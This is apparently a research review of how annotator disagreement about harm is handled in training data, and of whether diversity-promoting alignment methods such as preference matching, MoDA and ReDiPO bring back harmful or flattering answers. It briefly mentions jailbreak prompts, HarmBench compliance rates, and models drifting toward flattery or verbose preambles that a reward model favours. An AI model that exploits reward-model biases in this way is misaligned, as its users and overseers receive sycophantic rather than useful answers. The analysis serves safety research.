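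A rater's background only weakly predicts whether they will see a request as harmful. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. People disagreed most about requests of medium to high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm. Those who had experienced online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27%. A developer who recruits a demographically balanced panel will therefore still know little about how any one member will vote.

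### Training on every rating

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training data keep these disagreements. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 answers that a small model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings.

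Raters differed about 85% of the time, counting any difference, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing among five options at random would differ 96% of the time. The paper also found that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% refers to odds. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found no significant difference between men and women in how offensive they rated online comments, so the gap may be specific to prompts about gender.

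Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters by DPO, using the toxicity ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The number of unanimous answers below is a calculation from the rate of disagreement:

| What the training data kept | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
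| The average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Neither comparison shows that the disagreement itself helped, because the amounts of data differ too much. The consensus models, for example, trained on roughly a twentieth as many labels.

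Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority vote because both leave one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than majority vote, but it also removes the disagreement, so its advantage more likely comes from majority vote discarding information. With about three raters and five options, the raters will often all differ, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. For ratings of 2, 4 and 5, the rounded average is 4, while the "majority" could be any of the three. This would explain why majority vote did hardly any better than using one rater.

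Averaging also lets a strong objection change the label even when the objector is outvoted. If two people give an answer a toxicity rating of 2 and a third gives it a 5, the majority label is 2 but the average is 3. Keeping the strength of people's judgments seems to help more generally, since reducing the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree" cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. That comparison is also imperfect, because the two-point version left out neutral ratings.

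How the developer combined the ratings affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from men or women. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, about half the gap between averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote.

All of this concerns diversity in the labels. Ali and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of zero, where a model gives a single answer to each prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence that a broader spread of outputs is safer. Every version of the training also favored answers that people had rated as less toxic. None trained a model to give toxic answers in proportion to the number of people who found them acceptable, as preference matching would.

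### Majority labels for hate speech

The same loss of information affects classifiers that detect harmful text. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set were split only between hate speech and offensive. They infer that people draw the line between offense and hatred in different places. On the other 57%, at least one person labeled the post normal while another labeled it offensive or hate speech, so most of the disputes were about whether the post was harmful at all.

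Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the splits between "hate speech" and "offensive". The crowdworkers highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about such a post, both people highlighted more than half of the words that either one did. Some pairs highlighted identical words but chose different labels. However, each post had only three labels, so any particular 2–1 split could still be a mistake.

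Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small, old language model. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of votes for each label. The third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels separately and averaged the predictions. The first two were right on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones, while the third was right on 83% and 55%. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot solve the problem and that developers have to change how they collect labels.

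This conclusion goes further than the test allows, because accuracy here means matching the majority label. It doesn't measure whether a classifier has learned that a third of people would call a post merely offensive. The classifiers' confidence is more informative. When they misclassified a post that was split between hate speech and offensive, the one trained on majority labels was 71% confident on average, compared with 65% for the one trained on vote shares and 50% for the one trained on individual annotators. For preference matching, a classifier's errors do less damage when its confidence is low.

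### Errors that lean one way

Some disagreement about harm is still error, and the argument for majority voting depends on the errors canceling out. The analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that they may not. It compared each person's PluriHarms ratings for requests with similar meanings, and removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

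However, the lower ratings may not come from carelessness. The main measure counts two ratings as inconsistent if they are at least 15 points apart, and someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't produce such a gap. Filtering for consistency may therefore select strict people as well as careful ones. If so, some of the flipped verdicts depend on whose standards remain after filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

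There are other reasons to expect annotators' errors to lean in one direction. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. Annotators can also be more likely to miss harm than to see it where there is none, for instance when recognizing it requires knowing a slur or some chemistry.

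Errors of this kind break both majority voting and matching. Suppose 70% of annotators would object to an answer if they read it carefully, and the other 30% would prefer it to a safe alternative. If people who would object overlook the harm with probability m, the share of votes against the answer is

observed objections = true objections × (1 − m)

With m at 40%, objections fall from 70% to 42%. The table compares this with random slips that reverse 40% of all judgments, again with a neutral reference model:

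| | Votes for the harmful answer | Standard training, β = 0.1 | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30% | 0.02% | 30% |
| Slips in both directions | 46% | 17% | 46% |
| Overlooked harm | 58% | 96% | 58% |

Accidental labeling errors in both directions can't reverse the majority unless they affect more than half of judgments. But if enough annotators overlook a harm, the majority will prefer the harmful answer, and a model trained with standard methods will then give that answer nearly every time.

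Standard training tolerates this error when the true majority is large enough. If 90% of people would object to an answer but overlook the harm one time in five, the harmful answer gets 28% of the votes. Standard training would still reduce it to less than one answer in 10,000, while matching would produce it 28% of the time, up from 10% without the error.

Asking everyone twice doesn't reveal the direction of the errors. In the example with 70% true objections, 42% of votes are objections and 34% of people change sides when asked again. The same figures would result if only 36% of people truly objected and everyone voted against their true view 21% of the time, whether or not they objected. True objectors are therefore a majority in the first case but not in the second. A third round of questions could in principle separate the two cases, because 15% of people would object all three times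 in the first and 18% in the second. In practice, that would take many annotators, and their errors would have to be independent from one round to the next.

### Scoring disputed answers cautiously

Training can use disagreement as a warning without teaching the model to reproduce it in its answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) presents an early method for this. Its reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. The model learns from ordinary comparisons, treating the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B as the probability that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Answers that divide people should get wide distributions.

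The developer can then rank answers by a low percentile of the distribution instead of its mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, which for a bell curve is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A disputed answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33. A dull but uncontroversial answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.27, so it ranks higher.

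They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, where annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model could not see which question the annotators had been answering. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

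| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct about which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, since learning the distribution did not help by itself. A version that used bell curves showed the same pattern, with the rate falling from 30.5% to 20.3%. These results are for reward models from 2023, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores. A chatbot strongly optimized for those scores might produce harmful answers that the reward model wrongly rates as acceptable to everyone.

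In the reversed joke example, a cautious score could suppress the joke even though only 10% object, while standard training and matching would not. But it would also let any other small group suppress an answer it dislikes. In *ModelCitizens*, where outsiders often saw harm in posts that the group found harmless, a cautious score would tend to mark those posts as harmful. On the income survey, where every policy has opponents, it would favor answers that nobody objects to. Caution is easier to justify for instructions that could injure someone than for jokes or politics.

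A more selective approach is to predict what the people affected would think. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) describes a method that predicts how individual annotators would rate offensive text and flags cases where the targeted group would probably disagree with the majority, so that a moderator can review them. The model predicted the targeted group's overall ratings 22% better than the baseline. The method still requires someone to decide which group a text targets, and members of that group will disagree among themselves.

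### Judges that predict the split

Language models that stand in for annotators usually return one verdict per pair, which hides disagreement in the same way as a majority label. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, instead trained two open models with 7 and 9 billion parameters to state the probability that a person would prefer the second answer. Their best method rewards the judge with

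1 − (stated probability − vote)²

where the vote is 1 if the annotator chose the second answer and 0 otherwise. If 80% of people prefer the second answer, a judge that always says 100% earns 0.80 on average, while one that says 80% earns 0.84. The reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true share, so the judge can learn shares even if each pair has only one vote. In fact, 50,000 pairs with one vote each produced more accurate judges than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each.

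The trained judges also had less positional bias, the tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. When the two answers were swapped, the judges kept the same verdict 89% and 90% of the time. Without the training, the same models kept their verdict 73% and 50% of the time when asked directly for a probability, and 81% and 74% with the best alternative technique.

Learning vote shares may not have caused this improvement. The training data contained every pair in both orders with the vote reversed, so the judge could learn directly that order is irrelevant. The experiment did not compare it with a judge trained on the same swapped pairs but with majority labels. Position bias is also unusually easy to correct because everyone knows that position should have no effect, whereas nobody can create the equivalent of a swapped pair for a harm that most annotators overlook.

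The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a range of personas, so the judges learned disagreements among simulated people. On a separate set of 1,000 pairs with human labels, the judges agreed with the majority about 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That result shows how often they pick the more popular answer, but it gives little evidence about whether their predicted vote shares match those of real people.

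Judges without such training can be confidently wrong about harm. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of potentially harmful posts. All four became less certain as human annotators disagreed more, as a developer would want. But when they gave a post a rating that no human had given it, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones.

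## Whether broader outputs bring back harmful or poor responses

The disputed answers in the previous section all had real support among annotators. A model with broader outputs can also produce answers that almost nobody voted for, because there are so many such answers.

### The problem of many bad answers

Suppose a prompt has one good answer with a reward of 5 and 10,000 bad ones with a reward of 0. In any single comparison, 99.3% of annotators choose the good answer. Under preference matching, the good answer has a weight of exp(5), or about 148, and each bad one has a weight of 1. The good answer's probability is therefore

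148 ÷ (148 + 10,000) = 1.5%

With standard training at β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives every answer the same probability, the factor is exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹, instead of exp(5). The good answer therefore gets almost all the probability despite the 10,000 alternatives.

The Plackett-Luce model also predicts 1.5% if annotators choose from all 10,001 answers at once. Real people would surely pick the good answer far more often, so the figure reflects the model's assumptions more than anyone's preferences. Small errors in the votes lower the figure further. If everyone prefers the good answer but clicks the wrong one 2% of the time, the reward gap is only 3.9, and matching gives the good answer a probability of 0.5%.

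Matching would need a reward gap of 13.8 to give the good answer a 99% probability, which means that all but about one in a million annotators would have to prefer it to each bad one. With the original gap of 5, lowering the entropy weight, α, from 1 to 0.36 would also give the good answer a 99% probability.

A reference model that favors the good answer also helps, but only if training gives the reference model enough weight. If the reference model gives the good answer half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly, standard training at β = 1 raises the good answer to 99.3%, while SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 lowers it to 3.6%. These settings came close to the annotators' shares when there were two or three answers, but they offer little protection when there are thousands.

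### Restricting matching to plausible text

Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried plain preference matching. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, was about 7 for OPT-1.3B after standard training and 2,344 after matching. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 5.5 and 7.2. The researchers suspect the cause is the large number of possible answers. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, nearly all sequences of them are meaningless, and the reward model may score such sequences unreliably.

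Their remedy, conditional preference matching, sets a threshold on an answer's probability under the reference model. Answers above the threshold get the usual matching bonus, −ln π, where π is the policy's probability for the answer. Answers below it get −ln(π ÷ reference probability), which is an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1. At the optimum,

policy ∝ exp(reward) above the threshold

policy ∝ reference × exp(reward) below it

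Implausible answers can no longer dominate just by being numerous, because their reference probabilities add up to at most 1. Suppose the 10,000 bad answers are all below the threshold and together hold half of the reference model's probability. Their combined weight is 0.5 and the good answer's is 148, so the good answer now gets 99.7% of the probability.

The threshold doesn't filter out harmful answers that are fluent. If the reference model produces a demeaning joke in 5% of its answers, common wordings of the joke can easily pass, and matching then treats them like any other plausible answer. If all 10,000 bad answers pass, the good answer returns to 1.5%.

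However, Xiao and colleagues prove that their method matches preferences among the allowed answers, whatever rule defines them. A developer could therefore use a safety classifier to exclude the joke and still keep the remaining answers in proportion to the votes. Xiao and colleagues tested only the plausibility rule, though, and a safety classifier would leave flattery at its full share unless it counted flattery as harmful.

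### Inherited harms and preferred harms

A harmful mode (a cluster of similar harmful answers) can come from the reference model or from the annotators. The table compares two cases, each a choice between a harmful type of answer and a safe one. In the first, the reference model often produces the harmful type, but almost no annotator likes it. In the second, the reference model rarely produces it, but 10% of annotators prefer it.

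| | Inherited harm | Preferred harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0.1% |
| Annotators who prefer it | 0.1% | 10% |
| Standard training, β = 10 | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| SPL, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 0.07% | 5.3% |
| Preference matching | 0.1% | 10% |

Staying close to the reference model preserves the inherited harm, while matching almost removes it. But matching produces more of the preferred harm than staying close does, making it a hundred times as common as in the reference model.

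Annotators already reject the harmful answers a model inherits from pretraining, so training only has to follow their votes. When annotators prefer a harmful answer, a developer has to change the reward or exclude such answers.

*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, a 2026 paper on image generation, warns that training for diversity can weaken a model's existing safeguards and bring back violent or pornographic images. It recommends separate safety filters but does not measure how often such images return.

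### Rewarding variety only above a quality threshold

An entropy bonus rewards a rare answer even if it is rare because it is bad. Several methods avoid this by rewarding variety only among acceptable answers, as MARA does with its reward threshold.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a system prompt that assigns it a different numbered role each time ("You are role 1", and so on). The reward for each answer is

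quality reward + gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties

The gate is 1 if the answer's quality score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no credit for being different. The penalties apply to excessive length, language switching and faulty formatting, which can make answers look more varied than they are.

MoDA sets a separate threshold for each prompt, using the scores of five answers the model gave before training. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the mean and the highest score. If the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2. Because this standard is relative, if the original model answers a dangerous request badly all five times, a similarly bad answer can pass.

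With Qwen3-8B, average diversity, measured as the distance in meaning between answers, rose from 0.16 to 0.42 across four sets of creative and scientific prompts. Average accuracy on seven general tests, taken without the numbered roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. In the example behind the paper's title, the model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, diversity rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 and quality fell slightly.

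The gate seems to matter a great deal for accuracy. Rewarding only diversity produced the most varied answers of any version tested, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. Rewarding the sum of quality and diversity, without a gate, also lowered accuracy under the roles once diversity had a large weight.

None of these tests measured safety, and *Forty Shades of Blue* warns that MoDA could produce more varied unsafe answers. A safety test would have to include the numbered roles, because without them the model returns to its standard mode and the test could miss a harm that appears only when users ask for variety.

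### Filtering for safety before training

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) measured safety in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*. Their method, ReDiPO, takes variety from the base model. Base models often comply with harmful requests, so filtering is important.

For each prompt, ReDiPO collects 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model, which is the finished chatbot. The instruct model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while trying to keep their content. ReDiPO then uses a language model to remove unsafe answers and a reward model to remove those that score well below the instruct model's average. It pairs the remaining answers that have similar reward scores and labels the more unusual answer in each pair as preferred. Finally, it runs ordinary DPO on these pairs.

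Samuel and colleagues compared this with ordinary DPO and with DivPO, an earlier method that prefers rare high-scoring answers to common low-scoring ones. The table gives the number of distinct answers in ten attempts at an open-ended prompt, and the share of harmful requests from a test called HarmBench that the model fulfilled:

| | Qwen3-4B, distinct | Qwen3-4B, harmful | OLMo-3-7B, distinct | OLMo-3-7B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, distinct | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful |
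|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.8 | 41.3% | 8.2 | 55.4% | 8.8 | 52.5% |
| Instruct | 2.6 | 4.2% | 5.6 | 10.4% | 5.2 | 22.5% |
| DPO | 2.6 | 6.3% | 5.2 | 9.2% | 3.7 | 36.7% |
| DivPO | 2.6 | 5.0% | 5.2 | 9.2% | 5.0 | 25.0% |
| ReDiPO | 6.0 | 2.9% | 7.4 | 8.3% | 7.4 | 19.2% |

ReDiPO increased diversity by 134%, 33% and 44% over the instruct models, in each case recovering more than half of the diversity the instruct model had lost relative to its base model. When prompted ten times to name a combat sport, the Llama model trained with DPO output boxing every time, while the ReDiPO version also output wrestling, judo, karate and Brazilian jiu-jitsu.

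Its harmful rates were slightly lower than the instruct models', though each difference is within the margin of error. The combined results for the three models are a little more convincing, with 28 answers changing from harmful to safe and 12 from safe to harmful. Samuel and colleagues used only one HarmBench category, "direct" requests, which covers cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and harassment. They report a single rate for the whole category, so a decrease in harmful answers on one subject could hide an increase on another.

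Harm clearly increased only with ordinary DPO on Llama, where diversity also fell. Samuel and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by how well the answers followed instructions, which may have made the model more likely to follow harmful ones. Narrower outputs are therefore not automatically safer, since a model can converge on complying with harmful requests instead of refusing them.

A separate comparison on Qwen tested DDPO, which lacks such filters and gives a training pair more weight when its preferred answer is unusual. DDPO produced 6.8 distinct answers but fulfilled 29.6% of harmful requests. ReDiPO, using the same story prompts, produced 5.9 distinct answers and fulfilled 7.5% of harmful requests, while the instruct model fulfilled 4.2%. This is weak evidence that diversity itself caused the harm. DDPO trained on stories written by people, and its accuracy at following instructions fell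 from 82% to 57%, so the model may have lost much of its chatbot training, including its training to refuse harmful requests.

Samuel and colleagues did not test ReDiPO without its safety filter, so it is also unclear how much that filter contributed. It removed only 1 to 2% of the candidate answers, presumably because the prompts were ordinary requests for ideas, stories and facts. The quality filter then removed 48 to 59% of the rest. Without the quality filter, the harmful rate on OLMo was 9.2% instead of 8.3%, a difference of about two requests.

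### Harms that one answer per prompt can miss

Samuel and colleagues measured diversity by sampling ten answers at a temperature of 1, but measured safety from one answer per prompt at a temperature of zero. A model that refuses 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time would normally look perfectly safe in the safety test. The HarmBench results are good evidence that ReDiPO did not make compliance the usual response, but they provide almost no evidence about rarer responses, where one would expect a broader distribution to differ.

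If a harmful mode has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A kind of response that a model gives 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers and a 95% chance in 299. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that harmful answers from safety-tuned models turn up more often as samples become more numerous and more varied.

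Testing more prompts cannot fully replace sampling each prompt repeatedly. One answer to each of 10,000 prompts would give a good estimate of the average rate of harmful answers. But a 1% average could mean either that every prompt has a 1% risk or that one prompt in a hundred always produces harm, and the second problem is much easier to find and fix. Averages can also hide how severe some answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Mistral model's harmful answers had a fairly low mean toxicity of about 0.3, yet some were highly toxic.

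Zhang and colleagues ran a separate safety evaluation of verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, and report that the method did not reduce safety. This is somewhat reassuring because, according to their theory, the method recovers variety from the base model, and base models fulfilled about half of the harmful requests in the ReDiPO tests. The model may decide whether to refuse the whole request before it lists any answers, which would explain the result. If it complies, though, the user gets several harmful answers at once.

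No known experiment has drawn many samples per prompt to test directly whether entropy-regularized or matching objectives produce more harmful answers than standard training at equal quality. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes the wider question of how to make AI safe without making it homogeneous as understudied. A direct test would start every model from the same reference model and reward. It would also need a standard model sampled at a higher temperature until its quality matched, because lower quality alone might produce more harm.

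Based on the formulas, how often harmful responses return seems to depend heavily on α. If 10% of annotators prefer a harmful answer and the reference model favors neither side, an SPL policy gives that answer in 0.002% of outputs at α = 0.2, 1.2% at α = 0.5 and 10% at α = 1. Slocum and colleagues mostly used values of α near the low end of this range, so a reassuring safety result from their experiments would be weak evidence about the safety of matching annotators' preferences at α = 1.

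### When the gate has the same bias as the reward

MoDA and ReDiPO both measure quality with a reward model from the Skywork family. If the reward model favors flattering or long answers, those answers will pass the quality gate more easily, and the method may bring back the biases that a softer objective was supposed to limit.

*Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that its reward model tends to favor verbose answers. When trained with MoDA, GLM-4-9B learned to begin responses with pointless preambles such as "As a model", and its quality score on one creative benchmark fell from 4.1 to 2.7. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.3, so they explain less than half of the loss.

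How much bias a gate lets back in depends on how strict it is. Suppose half of all candidate answers flatter the user, and quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds. Flattery adds 0.41 to the reward, the amount that produces a 60/40 vote. If the model then chooses evenly among the answers that pass, the results are:

| Threshold, relative to a plain answer's average score | Plain answers that pass | Flattering answers that pass | Flattery in the outputs |
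|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below | 84% | 92% | 52% |
| Equal | 50% | 66% | 57% |
| 1 above | 16% | 28% | 64% |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 5.6% | 71% |

A lenient gate leaves less flattery than the 60% under preference matching, because the size of the reward no longer matters once an answer has passed. A strict gate leaves more, but still far less than the 98% under standard training at β = 0.1. The objection is right that gates let bias back in, but a gate that excludes only clearly bad answers lets in rather little. MoDA adds some more bias because its quality reward keeps rising past the threshold, up to a limit.

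ReDiPO limits the reward model's influence in another way. The reward model helps determine which answers enter the training data and which count as similar in quality, but not which answer in a pair is preferred. A long answer that passes the filter gets no further advantage from its length unless length also makes it more unusual. "Similar" is a loose standard, since two scores can differ by up to 6 points. If the scores were on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 6 would mean that 99.8% of annotators preferred one answer. Reducing the limit to 1 on OLMo lowered the number of distinct answers only from 7.4 to 6.9, so a developer could require closer matches with little loss of diversity.

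The separate safety judge in ReDiPO also partly answers the objection, because it doesn't depend on how the reward model scores quality. But the judge can also be biased, and if it misjudges some people's language or opinions, those may disappear from the outputs altogether. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which argues that safety favors uniform outputs while creative uses favor varied ones, cites research by Mire and colleagues in which reward models penalized African American English. With a gate, an answer in that dialect would have to be better in other respects to pass, so a small penalty could exclude it completely, whereas matching would only make it less common.

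Counting topics would not necessarily reveal that a filter had excluded a dialect or minority opinion. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used several automated evaluators to select 1,871 of 54,236 candidate training examples. The selection covered 184 of 200 clusters of meaning, compared with 187 for a random selection of the same size. The filter kept nearly all the subjects, but it could still have removed the same dialect or opinion from every one of them.
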